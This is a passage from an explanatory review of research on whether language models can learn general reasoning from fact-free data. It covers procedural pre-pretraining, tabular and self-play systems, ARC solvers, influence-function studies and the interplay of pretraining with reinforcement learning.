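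### From people to machines

Everyone in these studies already knew something when the study began. Even the youngest child in the schooling studies had years of experience and the inductive bias that evolution provides, whereas a neural network starts with random weights. Teaching adults a new skill is therefore more like giving extra training to a language model already trained on web text than like training one from scratch.

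This difference weakens both the discouraging and the encouraging results. Brain training may fail in adults because they already have whatever general machinery the exercises could build. A network with random weights has none, so similar exercises might help it much more. But a short lesson on sampling works because the learner can already read, recognise a sample and see that a rule applies to a restaurant. A random network would get almost nothing from the lesson.

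Working memory is also less of a constraint on machines. Nobody has found a reliable way to enlarge a person's working memory through practice, but developers can build a model that takes in longer texts. They can also train a network on billions of artificial examples, while the volunteers in n-back experiments practised for only a few hours.

The idea that transfer depends on what two tasks have in common doesn't rely on details of the brain, so it should apply to machines too. The lesson about control groups should also apply. If a network does better after practising on puzzles, researchers need to know whether it would have gained as much from the same amount of other training, and whether it improved on anything that doesn't resemble the puzzles. Researchers can also train a network on puzzles alone and test how well it reasons, an experiment they could never run on a child.

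## Learning to reason from data that contain no world facts

If a network trained only on artificial puzzles, with no names, dates or places in them, became a good general reasoner, the answer on the no-facts reading would be yes. Most researchers have instead trained a network briefly on fact-free data, a stage they call pre-pretraining, before ordinary pretraining on text. They then compare the result with a network trained only on text.

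### Brackets and lists

Balanced brackets are a popular choice for this stage. In the string "([{}])", the brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they opened. If the next symbol after "([{}" closes a bracket, it must be "]", because the square bracket is the most recent one still open. To predict this, a network has to keep track of the open brackets and find the most recent one, which may be a hundred symbols earlier.

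A sorting sequence consists of a random list, a separator and the same list in order, as in "3 1 2 | 1 2 3". The random list is unpredictable, so training counts only the errors after the separator. To predict the sorted list, the network has to find the smallest number, copy it, find the next smallest, and keep track of its progress. Memorizing old sequences hardly helps, because there are 10¹⁶ possible lists of eight items drawn from 100 symbols.

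Reading makes similar demands. In "The keys that the man next door left on our table are his", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "table" is closer. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, used this similarity to study inductive bias. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 first on data that followed a single structural rule, and then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. The rule gave each network a known bias before it saw any human language, so the researchers could measure how much that bias helped it learn one.

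### Which skills carry over

To find out what procedural data teach, Jiang and colleagues trained tiny networks, mostly with two layers, on one kind of procedural data and then on a test task. In the retrieval task, for example, a network was given 30 markers, each paired with a value, and had to output the value for one of them. The table gives average accuracy on each task, in percent.

| First stage of training | Retrieval | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Multiplication | Sorting |
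|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 59 | 76 | 43 | 83 |
| Brackets of 4 types | 98 | 53 | 36 | 47 | 56 |
| Brackets of 16 types | 97 | 88 | 84 | 39 | 96 |
| Copying a list | 19 | 55 | 43 | 47 | 20 |
| Merging two lists | 10 | 49 | 51 | 64 | 17 |
| Cellular automaton (rule 110) | 11 | 70 | 91 | not tested | 77 |
| Best data for the task, shuffled | 10 | 52 | 65 | 48 | 70 |

Bracket training greatly improved retrieval, probably because both tasks involve looking back for the one earlier symbol that fits. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called this an identical element. But the networks that trained on four types of bracket got much worse at reversed addition and sorting, and training on merging lists prepared networks very poorly for sorting them. So each kind of procedural data taught these networks particular operations, which helped with some tasks and interfered with others, rather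 than improving a general power of reasoning.

The last row of the table is a control. Jiang and colleagues took the most useful data for each task and shuffled the symbols within each sequence, which destroyed the pattern. Most of the benefit disappeared. To test whether the first stage had merely given the weights a better overall size, they also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which left their sizes unchanged. The benefit disappeared on every task except sorting, where some of it remained.

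To find out which layers held the useful changes, the researchers transferred only some of them. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. After training on copying, a network that kept all its weights scored 19% on retrieval, but one that kept only its attention layers and had its MLPs reset to random weights scored 99%. The MLPs had apparently learned computations that suited copying but interfered with retrieval.

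The layers can come from different networks. Jiang and colleagues combined attention layers trained to remove duplicates from a list with MLPs trained on the automaton. After further training, this hybrid averaged 89% on retrieval, sorting and the two kinds of addition, compared with 57% for networks that started from random weights.

For some narrow skills, pretraining on procedural data works better than pretraining on ordinary text. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a well-chosen procedural task prepared a small network for multiplication better than pretraining on a large collection of web pages.

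### From symbols to text

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger networks, with about 124 million parameters, on procedural data followed by web text, computer code or simple mathematics problems. After training on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a network needed only 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code, to reach the same loss as a network trained without procedural data. After 10.4 million, it needed 86% as much mathematics data. Each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of web text.

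The reduction in data was smaller for the largest models tested, which had 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 82 million procedural tokens, those models needed 66% of the usual text and 75% of the usual code.

These percentages make the benefit sound larger than it is. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. With the full amount of text, procedural data lowered the larger model's perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3, so its loss fell from 4.85 bits per token to 4.77. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a small improvement can take a lot of additional text to match.

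The gains on other tests were also modest. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on school science questions and from 27.6% to 28.3% on a test of common sense, where guessing would score about 25%. In programming, a small code model with procedural training solved a few short Python problems, while the same model without that training solved none in 80 attempts at each.

Keeping only the attention layers worked best for pure code, but keeping only the MLPs worked best for natural language, where it reduced the text required to 42% of the original amount. The natural-language result is odd because many researchers think MLPs are where language models store facts, and procedural data contain no facts to store. Jiang and colleagues don't have an explanation. MLPs may also do a lot of general processing, which would make it harder to remove facts from a model by removing parts of it.

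Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, suggest that a useful artificial language should have hierarchical structure, like the clauses in a sentence, and that a transformer should be able to learn it in a way that also works for longer strings. The best language they tried lets brackets of different types cross, as in "([)]". A network can follow this by keeping a separate count for each type of bracket, which is easier than remembering the order in which they all opened.

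A billion-parameter model that trained briefly on these strings needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion). Past a certain point, more bracket training did harm. Random strings made the models worse at learning language, and so did strings that repeated themselves. Copying had nonetheless been excellent preparation for retrieval in Jiang and colleagues' experiments when they kept only the attention layers.

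Hu and colleagues also found evidence that the models reused what they had learned from brackets. After bracket training, they identified which half of the attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on text and disabled the other half. The model predicted text much better than it did with a random half disabled, but worse than it did with all its heads, so bracket training hadn't taught it everything it needed for language.

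Bracket strings all follow the same few rules, so a model can learn those rules once and keep them in its weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which the rule kept changing. The training data were sequences of 12-by-12 grids, with each cell in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determined how each cell changed in response to its neighbours, and every sequence used a different network. To predict the next grid, a model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids in the same sequence. This is a form of in-context learning, one of the abilities that Karpathy wants a cognitive core to keep.

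After 164 million tokens of this, models with up to 3 billion parameters had 4% to 6% lower perplexity on web text, mathematics and code than models without it. On one collection of web text, the 3-billion-parameter model also reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.6 times as fast. The share of school mathematics problems that a smaller model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The gain was larger on a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts at each, from 25.9% to 36.5%.

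Lee and colleagues found that a first stage of training on automata prepared models better than one on ordinary text, even when the text stage had ten times as many tokens. They suggest that text is useful for training mainly because of its structure, not its meaning. If they are right, that would make it easier to separate reasoning from knowledge.

### Comparing like with like

A comparison with ordinary training is fair only if the ordinary training is done well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated the automaton experiment with its original settings and got a similar improvement, 5.4%. They then gave the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network, much smaller random starting values. Both models improved, but the one trained without automata improved more, which closed the gap. Much of the original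 gain seems to have come from making up for poor starting values.

Stern and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons between automata and text had put the version with text in both stages at an unnecessary disadvantage. Researchers had usually restarted the learning-rate schedule and reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, between the first stage and the main one, even when both stages used text. Stern and colleagues found that this reset makes the final loss on text worse.

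They next asked whether fact-free training is worth the computation it takes. Adding training on brackets and automata to the usual training helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When every model had the same total computing power, using some of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss than using all of it on text. This was true even for models trained repeatedly on only 100 million tokens of text, and for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

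One reason may be that models forget what they learned from the artificial data. Stern and colleagues found that this happened once their models began training on text. Mixing artificial data into the text throughout training prevented the forgetting, but didn't make the models significantly better at predicting text. The attention heads in Hu and colleagues' models could still have been a useful starting point for language, even if later training changed what they did.

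This is strong evidence against using brackets and automata to save computing power, but weaker evidence against procedural data in general, because Stern and colleagues didn't test the sorting and merging tasks that worked best for Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also saw a benefit even after 6.6 billion tokens of web text. Their tests with shuffled weights are inconclusive because they used only the tiny networks and didn't search for the best starting values for the ordinary model.

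A lower loss may not mean better language skills. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) found that models first trained on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata had a lower loss on text than models that started from random weights, but did not consistently do better on linguistic tests. Training on more text was also a more efficient way to improve the models.

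### Logic before language

Brackets and sorting have little to do with drawing conclusions, so Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tried formal logic instead. They collected 247 rules of inference and wrote a program to build proofs from them. The program starts with a conclusion such as "Q or P" and works backwards to premises that would establish it, such as "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". It can then find premises for each of those. It also makes copies of each proof with different letters, so that a model can't rely on particular symbols. During training, the model receives the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and must produce the next step.

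Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with three models that had started with brackets, with list tasks like Jiang and colleagues', or with random weights. They tested all four on 17 simple tasks involving string operations, word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of skills.

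| First stage of training | Average accuracy on 17 tasks (%) | Final perplexity | Relative fall in accuracy after removing 40% of weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 11.18 | 24.7 |
| List tasks | 76.8 | 11.09 | 31.6 |
| Brackets | 80.3 | 11.07 | 22.0 |
| Logic | 87.4 | 11.07 | 14.4 |

Logic and bracket training lowered perplexity by the same amount, about 1%, but the logic model was seven points more accurate. Stern and colleagues judged artificial data largely by its effect on loss, which could miss a difference like this. The model trained on list tasks had lower perplexity than the model with no first stage but did slightly worse on the 17 tasks. The choice of procedures a model practises therefore seems to matter a great deal.

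Some of the ten-point gap at the end of training could be chance. Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind for the full 100 billion tokens, and a second run might have given a different ranking. They also report that the logic model reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model. The ordinary model must therefore have reached 80% too, yet it finished at 77.3%, so scores may drop by several points late in training.

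The choice of tasks also favoured the artificial data. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a first stage reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model mastered. All four models scored similarly on a separate grammar test. None of the tests involved long arguments, and the researchers didn't check whether the advantage survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

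In all of these language experiments, researchers measured the benefit only after the models had trained on text full of facts. The results show that a model can learn operations from fact-free data and sometimes make good use of them later, but not that it would have reasoned well without the text, which taught it nearly everything else.

### Systems that never see ordinary text

TabPFN is probably the most useful system trained entirely on artificial data. It makes predictions from tables, such as whether a patient has a disease, given other patients' records. Its designers wrote a program that invents tables by drawing a random network of causes and effects and generating rows from it. They then trained a transformer to fill in a hidden column in each table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version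 trained on about 130 million of these tables.

A user gives TabPFN a real table with some of the answers missing, and it fills them in without any change to its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it made better predictions in a few seconds than standard methods did after four hours of tuning. Its training data contained no facts about patients, house prices or anything else, yet it learned a general method for finding patterns in tables. This is good evidence that training without facts can produce a method that works across many subjects.

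TabPFN has no information about what a column means. A doctor would expect age to help predict heart disease before seeing any records, but TabPFN has to infer this from the table each time. This lack of prior knowledge matters a lot when the table has five rows, though hardly at all when it has thousands.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes the same approach to text. Its model, PFLM, trains on sequences that share some statistical properties with human languages but no content or grammar with any of them. All of its information about English comes from the English text in its prompt.

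People decided what TabPFN's invented tables should look like. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of training data to a second network. This generator writes short programs in a language much like Brainfuck, and a learner network predicts their output one byte at a time. Both start from random weights. The generator could make the output hard to predict by writing programs that print random bytes, but the learner would gain nothing from them. So the researchers reward the generator for programs that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. In practice, this favours programs that the learner hasn't mastered but whose structure builds on what it has already learned.

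Cowsik and colleagues then measured the learner's loss on data it had never trained on, including text, computer code, images, speech, melodies and DNA. The loss fell steadily as they used more computing power. It fell much more slowly when the learner trained on random programs in the same language, so it mattered which programs the generator produced. They used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but never to adjust the weights.

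This is the closest anyone has come to the experiment that the no-facts reading calls for, and the result is impressive, but predicting English a little better than before is very different from understanding it. A learner that has never seen English can predict that a word already in the passage will appear again, or learn the patterns of spaces and punctuation. It has no basis for predicting "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", and no information about what a capital is. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and hope to teach structure that doesn't depend on "contingent information", meaning the particular facts and symbols of any one dataset.

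Agents in artificial worlds can also learn how to learn. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind put agents in randomly generated landscapes where they had to visit coloured spheres in an order they didn't know. Sometimes a second player who knew the order was present, and the agents learned to follow this player and remember the route after it left. They had trained only with computer-controlled experts, but could also follow a human player in a landscape that was new to them. The order was a fact about one world, and the agents had learned a method for getting such facts from others.

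Another DeepMind agent practised on a huge variety of small tasks in a three-dimensional world, and could then work out how to do new ones within minutes, about as fast as human players. It could handle a much wider range of tasks than AlphaZero, but only those built from the same kinds of objects and rules as its training tasks, and neither agent could work with documents such as contracts or bug reports.

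### Small solvers and large models

Small systems trained without world facts can be compared with large language models on the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no facts about history or geography, and each has a different rule.

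CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), does no training before it is given a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts a network of 76,000 parameters from random weights and adjusts them to describe that puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible. The shortest description tends to capture the rule, so the network can also produce the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test. Liao and Gu supplied its inductive bias by designing the network to treat all colours alike and to treat a grid the same way when it is rotated or reflected.

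The Tiny Recursive Model, from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), repeatedly runs one very small network, with about 7 million parameters, to improve a draft answer. It reached 45% on the same version. Unlike CompressARC, it trained on other ARC puzzles first, along with many recoloured and rotated copies. The puzzles contain no world facts, but people designed them to exercise ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The same design also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, but this required training a separate network on Sudoku.

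Both systems outscored many language models with thousands of times as many parameters, but large models have since overtaken them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough because the small systems' scores come from the public puzzles, while the foundation tests large models on puzzles it keeps private.

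The gap doesn't prove that knowing facts helps with coloured grids, because large models also have far more parameters and computing power, and many have had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning. Their developers may also have trained them on similar puzzles. Still, if facts seriously interfered with abstract reasoning, as Karpathy suspects, models that know many facts would probably struggle on a test like this, but they do extremely well.

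### Inventing tasks without starting from nothing

Absolute Zero (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a training method in which a language model learns to reason by solving problems that it sets itself about short Python programs. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves, and the most for one that it solves only occasionally.

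The method, described in the paper's subtitle as "zero data", uses no problems or solutions written by people. But the model had already been pretrained in the ordinary way on a huge amount of text and code. With random weights, it would almost never write a working Python program, so it would rarely earn a reward. The same problem led Han and colleagues to suggest starting with simpler puzzles.

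Cowsik and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. In their programming language every string of symbols runs, so even a random generator produces programs that run. Their learner also predicts the output byte by byte, so it gets some guidance from every byte instead of only from complete correct answers. However, nobody has shown that practising prediction in this way leads to the kind of problem-solving that Absolute Zero improves.

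Absolute Zero's results also suggest that pretraining matters. Zhao and colleagues found that average scores on mathematics and programming tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The larger models gained more even though they started out more capable. Training on the invented problems seems to have developed abilities that the models had already begun to acquire in pretraining.

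No published system has become broadly competent without learning from ordinary text, either directly or through another model that had. TabPFN, the game agents and the small ARC solvers each generalize to new cases, but only within one kind of problem. Nobody has found a set of artificial tasks that teaches a single network to handle tables, puzzles, arguments and plans, and researchers have used far less computing power to look for such a set than developers have used to train models on web text.

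It is also unclear how to test broad competence fairly. People usually judge general reasoning by asking questions in a human language, and a network can't learn English from brackets. One could try to teach it English with stories about invented people. In a similar experiment, *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained small models to write coherent English using simple stories produced by a large language model. But such stories still contain facts about the world. One about a girl and her dog takes for granted that dogs run, rain is wet and lost things can turn up again. Removing all such facts would leave very little English to learn from.

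## What reasoning in language models draws on

The prospects for a cognitive core depend partly on whether models trained on ordinary text solve new problems by applying general methods or by adapting memories of similar ones. One way to find out is to identify which training documents influence their answers.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, give an estimate instead. They show roughly how a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. The formula is:

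influence = a · H⁻¹ · d

Here d lists how a little more training on the document would push each weight, and a lists how much raising each weight would increase the log-probability of the answer. H describes how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has two weights, and training on the document would raise the first by 2 and the second by 1. Raising the first weight makes the answer more likely at a rate of 3, and raising the second makes it less likely at a rate of 1. Without H, the influence would be (2 × 3) − (1 × 1) = 5. With H, if the training data constrain the first weight four times as strongly as the second, the first term shrinks to a quarter of its size and the influence is 0.5. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

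Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, from the models' shared pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7 and calculated the slope of a line through two points. The larger one calculated slopes and solved simple equations.

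A document that teaches how to calculate a slope should help with two slope questions that use different numbers, whereas a document that only contains the answer to one should be little help with the other. In three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task, a document's influence on one question predicted its influence on others of the same kind. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did pairs of reasoning questions of different kinds. The correlations were strongest when the larger model calculated slopes.

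With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would be statistically significant, so significance alone is weak evidence. The control experiment is more convincing. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. Some of the original correlation seemed to come from the format of the steps, but more of it came from the procedure.

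They also looked for answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. They found the answer to a reasoning question only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 sums, other documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps but did not rank in the top 500.

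The top-ranked documents often explained the method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance. Code was also unusually common among the documents that made the models' answers less likely, so adding more code of any kind wouldn't necessarily help.

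Each document typically had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual answer containing the same amount of information. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining procedures from many documents rather than retrieving answers. This fits less well with a result from the larger model, where the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. If the model had learned a method from many sources, the influence on reasoning should be spread more widely. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact in many places to memorise it, but accept that the result could be noise.

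### How far to trust the rankings

Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. If the models relied on a few rare documents to reason, the sample would probably miss them. The researchers think such reliance is unlikely, because a model should hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. That is a good reply, but it also shows how easy the problems were, and reasoning about a medical case may depend much more on particular facts.

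Influence functions may not identify the right documents in the first place. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training pairs of small models. One model in each pair was trained on the full text, and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, so an influence function should rank them highly.

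The ranking worked much better for sentence patterns than for facts. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the best figure was 35%. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

A method that often misses the sentences stating a fact could also miss documents that contain the answer to a sum. This makes Ruis and colleagues' failure to find such answers weaker evidence than it first appears. Their positive finding is stronger evidence, because a faulty method would be unlikely to keep ranking explanations of slopes highly for slope questions. Sindlinger and colleagues' models were also far smaller than Command R, and influence functions may work differently on large models.

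The same experiment suggests that recalling a fact sometimes involves more than retrieving it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model had to pick each answer from a list, and related information can help it choose. Someone who has never read where a person was born might still guess Poland from a Polish surname.

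Two other studies support the idea that models learn procedures they can use widely. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on instructions, such as a program's source code, without showing how to carry them out. The models could then follow the instructions from memory, though less reliably than when the instructions were in the prompt. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models given extra training on invented algorithms written only in Python could also use those algorithms in other programming languages. Karpathy would hope for this result, since a model that stored only lines of Python would have had nothing to transfer.

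### Real names and invented names

Even if a model has learned general methods, its stored facts may still help it use them. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured how much by building two versions of the same world. They turned about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into more than 6,000 linked pages. One version used real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The facts were connected in the same way in both versions, so matching questions required the same reasoning.

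General facts, such as hospitals having doctors and a parent's parent being a grandparent, still held in the invented world. A model could therefore use its common sense in both worlds, but what it had memorized about particular people and places was useful only in the real one. Karpathy proposes a similar division between what a core should keep and what it should look up.

One task was to answer questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" (He was born in Vancouver, which is named after George Vancouver.) Gu and colleagues scored six models from 0 to 100 on how closely the wording of their answers matched the correct ones. With no pages to read, the models scored about 20 on questions about the real world and almost zero on questions about the invented one, because nobody could know those answers.

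A single search of the pages helped the models in both worlds, but more in the real one, so the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap shrank by about a quarter for GPT-5-mini and half for Gemini. When Gu and colleagues gave the models ten pages that included all the ones they needed, the gap disappeared, and some models did slightly better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names can bring up memories that distract a model from the text.

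These results are mixed evidence for a small core. The models didn't need to recognise a name to reason about it, and their memories could even get in the way, as Karpathy suspects. But finding the right pages was harder in the invented world. Like Lenat's stuck doctor, the models may not have known what to look for. The search tool may also have contributed, because it used a language model to index the pages and found fewer of the right ones when the names were unfamiliar.

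Stored facts helped more in the second task, which was to get from one page to another by clicking links. A model going from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, for example, might try the University of Toronto because both men have ties to Canada. When the models could see only link names, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Kimi K2 reached the target about 30 percentage points more often in the real world. For Gemini and two open models from OpenAI, the difference was about 20 points. Letting the models read each page closed about a third of the gap for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini.

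The models' written reasoning shows that much of this advantage came from knowledge they already had. In the real world, when the models could see only the links, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's mentioned something the model had not yet come across on any page. For example, one model inferred that Ghent probably led to pages about Brussels because both are in Belgium. When the models could read the pages, the rates fell to 35% for GPT-5-mini and 15% for Gemini.

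All six models had learned to work with facts already available, and a model that had always had to look facts up might have learned to search better. The experiment therefore measures how much current models gain from the facts they store, which may be more than a well-designed core would lose without them.

### What later training can add

Developers now improve models' reasoning with a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. If this stage could create new reasoning abilities by itself, pretraining on web text might matter less. But researchers can't easily tell which abilities are new, because they rarely know what was in the pretraining data.

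Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo from a series of clues. They could vary the number of operations in a problem separately from its setting, so the same calculation could be about zoo animals or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

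The researchers first pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to solve such problems at the first attempt, but didn't increase the share it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, it also got better at problems with 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved. So reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but in these experiments it worked best on problems just beyond what the model could reliably solve.

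The next experiment tested whether skills carry over to a new setting. The pretraining data included problems of every length in a familiar setting, but any problems in a rare setting had only two operations. Half of the later reinforcement learning used the rare setting. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models still couldn't solve problems in it after reinforcement learning. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

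This result seems encouraging for a core, because the models needed only the simplest problems from the rare setting and could use the harder methods they had learned in the familiar one. But 1% of a pretraining set of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice, and it is unclear what the models learned from it. They may have needed the arithmetic, or only to learn how the words of the new setting fitted into a kind of problem they already knew.

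Zhang and colleagues also tried an intermediate stage, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict the text of harder worked problems before reinforcement learning begins. With the same total computing power, this combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' expectation that training by rewards from the start would run into trouble.

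The study supports the view that reasoning needs earlier learning, but not that this learning must consist of world facts. The stories were made up, and the models learned almost nothing about the world from them apart from the names of ordinary things like zoos and schools. They could still combine simple steps into longer chains than they had practised. The models were tiny, however, and it is unknown whether anything similar holds for reasoning other than arithmetic.

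### Size, recall and reasoning

If facts take up more room than methods, extra parameters should help more with recall than with reasoning. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* by looking at how best to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and training data. For example, the same budget can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets and measured how well each predicted the answers to factual questions and programming problems.

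Larger models trained on less text did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on programming. The training data contained about three times as much factual text as code, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers varied the mixture at their smallest budget. Increasing the share of either kind of text raised the best model size for that skill. But even with equal shares of factual text and code, factual questions needed more parameters than programming did. The researchers think this is because facts are harder to compress.

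This agrees with Li's evidence that developers have found ways to fit skills, but not facts, into smaller models. But programming is a stand-in for reasoning here, and it also involves much recall. The best model size for programming tests seemed larger when a test covered more programming languages, perhaps because small models have trouble storing the details of rarely used ones. A model that reasoned in many fields might similarly need extra capacity for the conventions of each.

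Yang asked 15 finished models the same multiple-choice questions twice. The models had to answer immediately the first time and reason step by step the second time. Yang treats accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and any improvement the second time as a measure of reasoning. The table gives some of the results on MMLU, in percent.

| Model | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Wrong answers corrected by thinking | Right answers lost by thinking |
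|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 5.5 |

The larger models gave much better fast answers, but thinking didn't help them much more than it helped the smaller ones. When the models thought slowly, size helped mainly by making them less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Llama 70B corrected a slightly smaller share of its mistakes than Llama 8B did. QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, corrected far more than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. This suggests that training matters more than size for correcting mistakes, at least above a few billion parameters.

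The effect of thinking also varied by subject. It raised accuracy in mathematics by an average of 19 points, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in politics. Yang's explanation is that reasoning can't supply facts the model doesn't have, but gives it more chances to make errors.

Yang's method is too simple to separate knowledge from reasoning completely. A model can do some calculation inside the network before it writes anything, so a correct fast answer to 7 − 4 need not come from memory. Also, a model that already gets 80% right can gain at most 20 percentage points from thinking. Measuring the share of mistakes that thinking corrects avoids this limit, but the mistakes large models still make are probably harder to fix.

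### Reasoning in order to remember

Yang's division also assumes that thinking doesn't improve recall, which is wrong for some models. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested models on trivia questions without letting them look anything up. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 45% right when it had to answer at once and 60% when it could think first. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia might likewise run through its large cities, recall that the capital was purpose-built, and come up with Canberra.

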